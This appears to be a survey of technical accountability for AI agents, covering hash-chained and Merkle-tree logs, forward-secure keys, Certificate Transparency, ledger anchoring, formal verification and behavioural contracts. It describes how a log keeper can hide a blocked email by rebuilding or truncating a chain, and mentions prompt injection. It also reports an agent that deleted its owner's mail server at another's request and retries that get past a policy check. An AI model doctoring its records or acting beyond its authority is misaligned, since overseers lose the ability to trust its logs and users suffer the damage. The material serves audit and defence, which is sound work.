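# Accountability for AI Systems through Tamper-Evident Logs, Formal Verification and Behavioural Contracts

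## What accountability asks of an AI system

Accountability for an AI system means someone can determine whether the system complied with a stated rule and who must answer for a breach. Researchers in computer security, software engineering and law have proposed three technical ways to achieve this: keeping records that nobody can alter unnoticed, proving properties of a system before anyone uses it, and checking the system against a written contract while it runs. Accountability has become more pressing since companies began to deploy AI agents, which send messages, make payments and delete files as well as producing text.

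In a hypothetical teaching case, a firm's agent may read one folder of documents, summarise them and email them. A person must approve every email that carries an attachment to an outside address. The agent sends such an email, and the next day the recipient complains that it disclosed something it should not have. The firm must then be able to establish what happened, whether the agent kept the rule, and who must answer for the result. The case comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), where the agent reads customer records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved it to a firm with a document folder and added the approval rule and the mechanisms around it.

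Three programs in the firm keep some record of the email. The software that runs the agent keeps a log. An authorisation server records each grant it issues (a permission to send particular documents to a particular recipient) and who approved it. The mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, records each delivery. Many deployments record much less. According to Nian and colleagues, the three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most agent systems now in use, because their logs often leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and are seldom protected against silent editing.

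### Agents, harnesses and traces

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which lets it act outside the conversation. The model itself only produces text, some of which requests actions such as opening a file or sending an email. Another program, the harness, carries out these requests. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened. The harness passes each request to the tool and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the model gives its final answer.

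The ordered sequence of states, actions and results in one run is the agent's trace. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) writes it as

τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, s₁, …, y)

where each s is a state of the environment, each a is a tool call or reasoning step that the agent proposes, each o is what the tool or environment returns, and y is the final decision and reply. In the email case, s₀ includes the folder and the grants as they stood at the start. An early action opens a file, and the observation after it is the file's text. A later action asks the mail tool to send a given attachment to a given address.

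A log is someone's account of a trace, and it can mislead even when every line is true. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and the agent then reworded the email and obtained approval. A log that lists only the file query and the final email is accurate but incomplete. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor who reads it cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

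### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal: an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to meet that goal. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

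They derive what auditability requires from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit (no longer a state), c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding of compliance or violation, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. If any element is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. A third possible finding is that compliance is undecidable. This would be the finding for the approval rule if the firm's records had no field for approvals, however many other events they contained.

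Auditability in this sense is separate from good behaviour, so an agent that often misbehaves may still be easy to audit. A perfectly aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers and users intend, would be unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records.

Political and legal scholars use a more demanding definition of accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An auditor who traces the email to a faulty mail tool has found the responsible component, as *Auditable Agents* defines it. Most of the work remains under Bovens's definition, because a mail tool cannot justify itself to a court or pay damages. This difference in definition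 causes part of the disagreement over technical accountability.

### Hashes, signatures and specifications

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file or other data. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the email case, the grant specifies the hash of the attachment, and the gateway computes the hash of whatever file it delivers. If the two hashes match, the document that left the firm is the one the grant covers.

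A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature from the data and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true. Dai and colleagues use the word "seal" for a hash or signature that a harness computes over its own record, and stress that a seal protects the record only once it has been written.

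A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough that someone can check the system against it. The firm in the example might tell its clients that "a person approves every external email", but that is not yet precise enough to be a specification. Zhao and colleagues turn it into policy P-7, version 3, which requires each email that carries an attachment outside the firm's domain to fall within a grant from the authorisation server that names the email's recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email is sent, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

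P-7 is more precise than the sentence it replaces, but it covers less because it excludes emails without attachments. It also does not address confidentiality. The agent could comply fully with P-7, with a person's approval for exactly the right file, and the recipient's complaint could still be justified.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that software should produce evidence of its own compliance predates language-model agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an article by computer scientists and lawyers, examined computer systems that approve loans, grant visas and select taxpayers for audit. Legal scholars had mostly called for transparency, above all the disclosure of source code. The article argued that disclosure is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people cannot read source code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program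 will do. A tax authority also has good reason to hide its selection rule from people who would use it to evade tax. Even if the authority publishes the rule, a taxpayer may not know whether it was applied in her case.

Their alternative was to build the evidence into the system from the start, in the following steps:

1. The agency fixes its decision rule in software and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope: it hides the rule, but the agency cannot swap the contents later without detection.
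2. For each decision, the agency publishes further commitments to the inputs and to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. The proof shows that the sealed rule, when applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome.
4. If somebody contests the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

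An agency has what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity when it makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. They showed how the US State Department could run its diversity visa lottery so that the public can verify this. They also said that procedural regularity does not make the rules good.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, widened the question from single decisions to everything AI developers say about their systems. Companies had published many non-binding ethics principles that outsiders could not check. The report recommended that developers make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that can be supported or challenged with evidence and arguments. It grouped the ways of checking such claims into institutional mechanisms (such as third-party audits), software mechanisms and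 hardware mechanisms. The software mechanisms included audit trails, with aircraft flight recorders as a precedent, and the report urged standards bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses.

Both schemes are harder to apply to agents. Kroll and colleagues' method requires a program that an overseer can replay, so the program's designers must capture every interaction with the environment as an explicit input. An agent gathers its inputs from files, web pages and other agents as it works, and the same instruction may lead to different actions on different runs. Its errors also take effect immediately. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper does not resolve whether the fault lies with the agent that carried out the request, the framework developers who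 gave it unrestricted access to the command line, or the company whose training left the model open to such escalation.

### Three technical proposals and an institutional view

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live, which settings were active and who approved the release. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A tamper-evident audit trail would put them in one chronological ledger where any later change can be detected, and would record each technical event alongside the human approval or waiver that allowed it. Because the approach does not require anyone to understand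 the model's inner workings, it can be used with the opaque systems that companies already run.

Formal verification aims to rule out a breach, whereas a record can only show that one occurred. A mathematical proof about a program covers its behaviour under all conditions, within the proof's assumptions, while a test covers only the cases the tester thought of. A machine can check the proof. Kroll and colleagues note that Airbus has used such methods on flight software and that researchers have verified whole operating systems. Brundage and colleagues add that testing typically cannot give these guarantees. In the email case, a proof might establish that the program in front of the mail gateway never releases an attachment without a valid grant, whatever email the agent composes.

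Behavioural contracts apply the check during the run. They descend from design by contract, a software engineering tradition in which each component states what it requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that older verification methods do not carry over directly because people instruct agents in ordinary language and agents behave probabilistically. A contract in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore has five parts: the context and preconditions, the requests it covers, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading the trace, and the limits within which the agent must stay. The acceptable outcomes may include declining the task or passing it to a person. Software that enforces the contract would hold the email until a grant existed. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which focuses on time and resource limits, presents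 such formal governance as essential for both accountability and cost control.

On a fourth view, accountability depends more on institutions than on artefacts such as logs, proofs and contracts. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) made an early version of this argument in reply to *Accountable Algorithms*. It argued that bias often arises from broader social processes outside the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, which governs models and systems as separate technical objects and pays less attention to how agents operate in real settings. Responsibility is divided among many parties, and the authorities may lack the capacity to monitor what agents do. On this view, accountability in the email case depends on whether a regulator, a court or a client can make the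 firm explain itself and bear the consequences.

### Four open questions

Few of these authors regard their own approach as sufficient. Kroll and colleagues wanted tools built in from the design stage so that systems could be reviewed later. Brundage and colleagues held that people are ultimately responsible for AI development, and that verification needs the support of oversight bodies. Ojewale and colleagues say accountability requires identifiable actors and possible consequences as well as records. Nian and colleagues give a practical reason for combining methods. Before deployment, an inspector can read the code but cannot see what the agent will do, and afterwards an auditor cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. Software can both block an action and record it only while the agent is running. The disagreements concern four questions about how far each method can be relied on.

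Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one only the harness wrote the record, so auditors have to rely on records written by the software they are auditing. Zhao and colleagues make the writer's identity part of their definition of a checkable claim.

Engineers have used formal proofs to verify flight software, but neural networks are harder to verify this way because they have no readable design to reason about. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues judged that formal verification techniques for machine-learning models were still at an early stage.

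It is unclear whether people can write the rules that matter precisely enough for a machine to check. Nian and colleagues confine their framework to structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that approval must precede sending. But the complaint in the email case is about what the message revealed, and whether a message breaks a rule against revealing confidential information depends on what it means.

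Technical evidence alone may not make anyone answerable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even with every record, an auditor cannot establish what the person who approved an email understood, or who is legally responsible for the email.

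## The case for tamper-evident records, and how they work

An auditor usually arrives after the event. In the email case, a court might ask questions years later, when the only record of the run is the one the firm kept, and the firm has an interest in what it contains. If an administrator can edit the log, a genuine log and a doctored one will look alike. The honest firm suffers most from this, because it cannot prove that its log is unaltered.

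Paper gives some protection against undetected changes. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, describe an inventor's lab notebook with dated entries, numbered pages sewn into the binding and perhaps a notary's stamp. Tampering with it will probably leave marks, whereas editing a digital file need not leave any. According to Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, experienced intruders often attack the logging system first, to hide their traces or frame somebody else. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, also consider insiders with high-level access as possible attackers. They accept that it may be impossible to stop the keeper of a log from altering it, and aim to guarantee that others can detect the alteration.

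The strongest argument for tamper-evident records is that an auditor can check them without understanding the model or trusting the person who hands over the file. The auditor needs only a short value that somebody fixed before the dispute began. Keeping the records also takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

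### A chain of fingerprints

The basic construction is the hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before it. Suppose the harness in the email case writes four entries, e₁ to e₄, including one for an early draft that the policy check blocked. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the harness computes

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

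and stores each value beside its entry. The table uses invented four-character fingerprints. Real ones are commonly 32 bytes long.

| Entry | Text in the log | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent writes summary.pdf from the folder | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Policy check blocks an email with summary.pdf | b27c | 90d4 |
| 3 | Manager approves a grant for summary.pdf | 58e0 | c61b |
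| 4 | Agent sends the email | e913 | 17af |

An administrator who wants to hide the blocked draft changes "blocks" to "passes" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the chain now gets 90d4 where the log has b27c. If the administrator also replaces b27c, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the harness used b27c to compute 58e0. Repairing entry 3 moves the mismatch to entry 4.

The administrator can also repair entry 4. H is a public function that uses no secret, so anyone with write access to the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from the edit onwards and store the new values in the right-hand column. The forged chain then passes every internal check. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, which shows that the agent obtained approval and sent nothing. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a privacy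 layer for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, and acknowledges that the layer's hash-chained audit list exposes changes to the remaining entries but not the removal of entries from the end.

A bare chain therefore protects against accidents and careless editors. More importantly, its last fingerprint, h₄, fixes the content and order of all four entries. To protect the whole log, it is enough to keep that 32-byte fingerprint where the log's keeper cannot change it.

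### Signatures and keys that the machine destroys

The harness could sign each new fingerprint, so that an outsider would need the signing key to alter the file undetected. But the key is usually stored on the same machine as the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets both. Signing also doesn't prevent the firm from altering the log, because the firm already holds the key. A signature is still useful against the firm if somebody else keeps a copy of the signed fingerprint, because the firm cannot plausibly deny having signed it.

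Cryptographers dealt with the intruder by replacing the key as the log grows and destroying the old ones, a property known as forward security. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, with first defining the property for audit logs, in work that goes back to 1998. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a similar scheme around two machines, an exposed one that keeps the log and a trusted one elsewhere that hears from it only occasionally. With the numbering of the example, it works as follows:

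1. The two machines agree on a secret starting key, A₁.
2. When the exposed machine writes entry i, it adds the entry to the hash chain and uses the key Aᵢ to compute an authentication code over the newest fingerprint. Such a code resembles a signature, except that the same secret key both makes it and checks it.
3. The machine computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ for good.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds A₅. Forging the code on entry 2 would require A₂, and nobody knows how to reverse the hash function to recover A₂ from A₅. The trusted machine still has A₁, from which it can derive every later key and check every code. The exposed machine also encrypts each entry under a key derived from Aᵢ, so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries either.

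Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge limits to their scheme. Once an intruder controls the machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires write-once media, such as a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A machine with a fast, reliable and permanent link to the trusted machine does not need the scheme, because it can send every entry there immediately.

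The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. A firm that secretly saved A₁ could rewrite its log at any time, so forward security protects the firm from a later intruder much better than it protects a client from the firm.

Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. First, an intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log, because the remaining entries carry valid codes and the trusted machine has no record of how many there should be. Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a special closing entry, but a log still in use does not have one yet. Second, an intruder can alter old entries, rebuild the chain and cover it with a fresh code made with the stolen key. This deceives anyone who reads the log on the exposed machine and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the latest code. The old codes no longer match, but nobody notices until the trusted machine checks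 them one by one.

To fix this, they combined each new signature into a single running signature and erased the separate ones. After entry 4, the machine holds only a signature over all four entries, and an intruder cannot recover the signature that covered only the first two. In a variant of the scheme, anyone with a public key can check the log. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, had already separated writing a log from verifying it in this way. The separation matters because anyone who can check a secret-key code can also forge one.

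### Timestamps and checkpoints

Records can constrain the firm itself only if someone outside it holds some of the evidence. Haber and Stornetta started with a time-stamping service. The client sends only the hash of a document, which keeps the contents private. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. If the service is honest, the client can later prove that the document existed by that time.

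Haber and Stornetta then considered the case of a dishonest service. In their linking scheme, the service must include data from the previous request in each certificate, so that the certificates of unrelated clients form one chain. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other clients already hold. To post-date one, it would need hashes that nobody has submitted yet. The service could cheat only by fabricating a chain so long that a challenger gives up following it.

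Their alternative scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines, effectively at random, which k other clients sign and date it. If a tenth of all clients are dishonest and k is 20, a forger can expect to try about 10²⁰ hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest clients.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), to show that a document is older than some moment, its author must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. To show that it is newer than some moment, the author must include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then.

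A newspaper notice is one such observable event. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the chain's latest hash printed in the *New York Times*. To rewrite its chain unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

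The printed hash is a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, held by a party that does not control the log. In the email case, the firm could send its newest hash to the client every evening. Suppose the client receives e913. If the administrator then edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain, the final hash becomes 17af, and if the administrator removes entry 4, it becomes 58e0. Neither matches e913, so the client can tell that the log has changed without having stored any of it.

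The log's keeper can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave a smaller gap than daily ones. Somebody also has to check the log against its checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach stress that a keeper who knows nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint can freely alter the entries it covers.

### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry in a hash chain is slow, because an auditor has to work through everything written since to confirm that the entry belongs under today's checkpoint. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, that means about half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes. The auditor may also have no right to see the other entries, which could concern other clients.

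A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints in pairs to avoid this. For the four entries of the email log, the harness computes

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)

p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)

R = H(p ‖ q)

The root R serves as the checkpoint, since a change to any entry changes it. (Practical designs put a different marker in front of entries and of inner values before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

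An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is under the root. For entry 2, the keeper sends the entry with a and q. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get p, combines p and q, and compares the result with R. If they match, entry 2 is the one that the harness put there. The auditor sees only fingerprints of the other three entries.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so its proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash. On a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

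A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with exactly the entries of a shorter one. Suppose the client holds R, the root over four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The keeper sends one value, the combined hash s of entries 5 to 8. If H(R ‖ s) equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged, and the client can replace the old checkpoint with the new one. Logs of other sizes can need more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the upper bound as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. A keeper who replaces the last entries of the shorter log with different ones cannot produce such a proof.

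Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that an auditor can also search it. Suppose the harness flags every entry that records an email to an outside address. Each inner value of the tree is then flagged if anything beneath it is, and the hashes cover the flags. When the auditor asks for all flagged entries, the keeper returns them and replaces each unflagged branch with a stub. The auditor can then check that no stub is flagged, which proves that the keeper left out no flagged entry, provided that the harness set the flags correctly. The keeper can use the same method to delete old entries under an agreed retention rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

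### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these ideas protects web browsing. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement by a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to the bank's website. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who tricks or corrupts one of them can impersonate the bank, and before public logging the bank might never have found out.

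Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public Merkle-tree logs. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a preliminary version to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The authority includes these promises in the certificate, and browsers reject certificates that lack them. Other organisations, called monitors, regularly download the new entries, check that the log has only grown, and look for certificates that a site's owner did not order. A log lets the people harmed by a false certificate discover it and have it revoked but, as Laurie and colleagues stress, does not prevent it from being issued.

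*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chrome, Safari and Brave require the receipts and that most authorities comply. It also reports that six organisations, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, operate logs, and 13 run monitors. Much of this success comes from the browsers, which reject unlogged certificates and so give authorities a reason to record even those they might prefer to hide.

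The design has a known gap called a split view. Suppose an attacker has a false certificate for the bank and the help of a dishonest log operator. The operator keeps two trees and shows the victim's browser the one that contains the false certificate, while the bank and the monitors see the one without it. Each tree has its own signed root, and its inclusion and consistency proofs are all valid, so neither side can detect the fraud alone. If the two sides compared roots for the same moment, they would have two contradictory statements, both signed by the operator.

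In practice, browsers and monitors have no standard way to compare the roots they have seen. Researchers have proposed gossip protocols for exchanging them, but Kong and colleagues report that nobody has standardised or deployed these protocols. Laurie and colleagues accept that, for now, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring receipts from more than one log, typically two. But the certificate authority chooses the logs from an approved list, so a corrupt authority could choose ones that would collude with it.

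Witnesses offer a more direct remedy. According to transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025), a witness checks that a log has only grown since the last checkpoint before countersigning the new one. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets a user require countersignatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof. To show two different histories, the operator would then have to corrupt enough witnesses to form a quorum for each. Kong and colleagues give the existing monitors a similar joint role, and their prototype ran with 32 monitors, up to eight of which could be dishonest.

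The logs also have to keep up as certificates become more numerous, because each lasts for less time, and larger, because of signatures that resist quantum computers. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes building the public log into the certificate itself, which would reduce the overhead.

An agent's log has the same weakness. The firm in the email case could give its client one history and a regulator another, each with valid proofs, and only a comparison of checkpoints would reveal the discrepancy.

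### What a shared ledger adds

A blockchain is a ledger that many parties keep copies of and none can rewrite alone. Anchoring a log means writing its checkpoints to such a ledger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups log entries into batches, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and publishes one 32-byte value per batch with a pointer to the previous one. The entries stay off the ledger.

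An anchored checkpoint does the same job as Surety's newspaper notice, with some advantages. The parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on who would hold the checkpoints, everybody reads the same published value, and the value survives if the firm goes out of business. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost from 100 transactions on a test network for Base, a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per checkpoint. Fees on such networks vary, and more frequent checkpoints cost more.

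Even with a ledger, a verifier has to learn from another source which account belongs to the firm, because a firm with two accounts could anchor a different history in each. The ledger preserves only the checkpoint, so the parties must arrange separately to keep and disclose the entries. Many of the cheaper networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage at that operator delays the next checkpoint.

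Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend conventional methods for routine cases. A hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a firm's internal audits, and two organisations that already agree on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamp authority cheaper and simpler. In the email case, the client could just keep the firm's checkpoints. Anchoring becomes worth its cost when someone unconnected to either party may later have to judge a dispute between them.

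### The exact guarantee

Crosby and Wallach define the property that these constructions provide. Suppose the keeper presents an earlier checkpoint over m entries and a later one over n entries as belonging to the same log, and a valid consistency proof links them. If valid inclusion proofs show entry x at position i under the earlier checkpoint and entry y at the same position under the later one, where i is among the first m positions, then x and y are identical. The keeper cannot change, remove, insert or reorder entries under the earlier checkpoint and still satisfy someone who holds it.

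The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash or, where the scheme uses signatures, forge one.
- The holder received the checkpoint before the tampering, and the keeper cannot replace the holder's copy.
- Somebody asks for the proofs and checks them.
- Everyone who relies on the log sees the same checkpoints, because they compare them, read them from one public place or require countersignatures from a quorum with enough honest witnesses.

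Forward-secure keys protect only entries written before a break-in, and only if the machine erased each old key and the starting key stayed secret. In schemes without a running signature or an outside checkpoint, the verifier must also know how long the log should be.

If a keeper destroys the entire log, the holder of a checkpoint can prove that records are missing but cannot reconstruct them without another copy. A false entry also gets the same protection as a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their design goals, since no fingerprint can cover an event that never reached the recorder.

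## Tamper-evident logs built for AI models and agents

A hash chain protects whatever text the harness puts into it, so an agent's log is only as useful as its entries. Ordinary software logs mostly list executed operations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a line that reads "payment executed", with no link to what the user wanted, who approved the payment or which agent passed the task on. In another example from the paper, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Logs of executed operations would not show which of the three agents was at fault.

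### What ordinary logs leave out

An agent's behaviour depends on text and settings that can change without a code change. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the record of each deployment to identify the model version, the prompt template, the settings that control how varied the output is, the search and tool configuration, and any safety filters.

The log also needs the full arguments of each tool call. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records that an agent queried a database, but not the query or the result. They measure this weakness with action coverage, which is the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity, which is the average fraction of necessary fields preserved for those actions. The database log could score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

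In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in a document can lead an agent to take a harmful action many steps after reading it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record a hash of each source the agent read, to make such actions traceable. They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

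Logs can easily miss refusals and retries. If a log contains no refusals, either the policy check refused nothing or the harness failed to record a refusal. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, but treat the problem as open. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) traced sessions of the coding agent Codex, which can notify other software before and after a tool call and when it asks for permission. Some tool calls may bypass these notifications, so Kim and colleagues also kept the whole session transcript and flagged any line their software could not interpret.

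Approvals and delegation need their own log fields because a valid login reveals little about who authorised an action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

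### One record, field by field

The table shows an invented record of the email. It has the eight fields that Bindschaedler and colleagues use to describe each agent action, plus the record's position in the chain, the model and prompt versions, and a pointer to the earlier attempt.

| Field | Content | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Entry 4, 14:06:31, previous fingerprint 58e0 | Places the email in the hash chain |
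| Model and prompt | Model version 3.1, prompt version 12 | Identifies the system that was live |
| Intent | Send summary.pdf (hash 6d1f) to lee@client.example, with the full subject and text | Shows what the model proposed |
| Earlier attempt | Entry 2, which P-7 blocked for lack of a grant | Reveals the retry |
| Policy check | P-7, version 3: allow, with the result of each condition | Shows which rule applied, and why the email passed |
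| Approval | Grant 88 for lee@client.example and 6d1f; R. Osei, signed in, approved it at 14:05:10; text of the approval screen; signature | Shows who approved what, and what the screen displayed |
| Execution | Call to the mail tool with the same recipient and hash | Reveals any change after the approval |
| Effects | Gateway accepted message 5521 | Leads to the gateway's own record |
| Context | Hashes of the four documents the agent read; live system, not a test | Shows where leaked or malicious text may have come from |
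| Code | Hashes of the harness and the mail tool | Identifies the software that ran |
| Delegation | Request from J. Marsh, for one folder; no other agent | Shows whose authority the agent used |

The policy field resembles the audit events in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which contain the result of every rule and the policy version. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval include a signature that ties the approver to this particular action.

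Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check on the resulting action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct match. They wrote the queries themselves and did not compare their system with a mature audit product.

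Suppose now that the harness leaves out the approver and records only that grant 88 received approval at 14:05:10. P-7 does not count grants that the agent obtained on its own behalf, so this record is consistent with both compliance and a breach. Nian and colleagues state the general result. Let F be the set of fields that a structural rule π requires, and let S be the steps in the run whose records could supply them. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the log and ⊥ means undecidable. This follows because deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the records of S lack at least one.

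The result depends on a strict reading of "requires". If grant 88 named a different recipient, the email would break P-7 no matter who approved it, and the incomplete record would be enough to show it. But to establish compliance, an auditor has to check every condition, so a missing field is most damaging to a firm that kept the rule and wants to prove it. In the email case, the authorisation server also stores who approved the grant, so the auditor could recover the missing field from it.

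### Records across a model's life cycle

Some of the facts in the table date from long before the run, when somebody chose the model, tested it and approved its release. Ojewale and colleagues collect such events, from the first training data to the handling of incidents. Small programs called emitters report technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change of prompt. People enter three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, which are statements about matters such as licensing or testing. The entry for each decision includes its owner, the reason and the systems it covers.

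All events share a short list of core fields, and an industry can add its own requirements. For example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment. Companies that will not share their raw logs can publish signed references and hashes instead, so a bank could link its log to its model supplier's without seeing the training data.

The researchers built a small Python library to show that the design works with common tools. It writes each event as a line of text in a hash-chained file, and its verifier reports the first line that fails to match. They published no speed measurements or tampering tests. They state that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but a bare hash chain cannot detect the removal of entries from the end. Nian and colleagues add that the scheme covers the life of a model rather than the run of an agent, with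 event types for training and deployment but none for tool calls, retries or handovers between agents.

### Recorders for agent runs

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library for reviewers who want to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. The library has six event types: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. Each event links to the earlier events it depends on. A reviewer could follow these links from an agent's summary back to the model output behind it, then to the passages the agent retrieved, and finally to the original documents.

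Aegis controls and records an agent's actions. Nian and colleagues, some of whom developed Aegis, say it intercepts each tool call before it runs. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs a record of the call and adds the record to a hash chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of events, and checkpoints on a public ledger. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a signed, hash-chained log for agents that work across organisations.

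| System | Tested by | Time | Attacks tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Nakrani | 22.42 µs per event, against 0.24 µs for an unprotected list | 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings of the log | Caught all |
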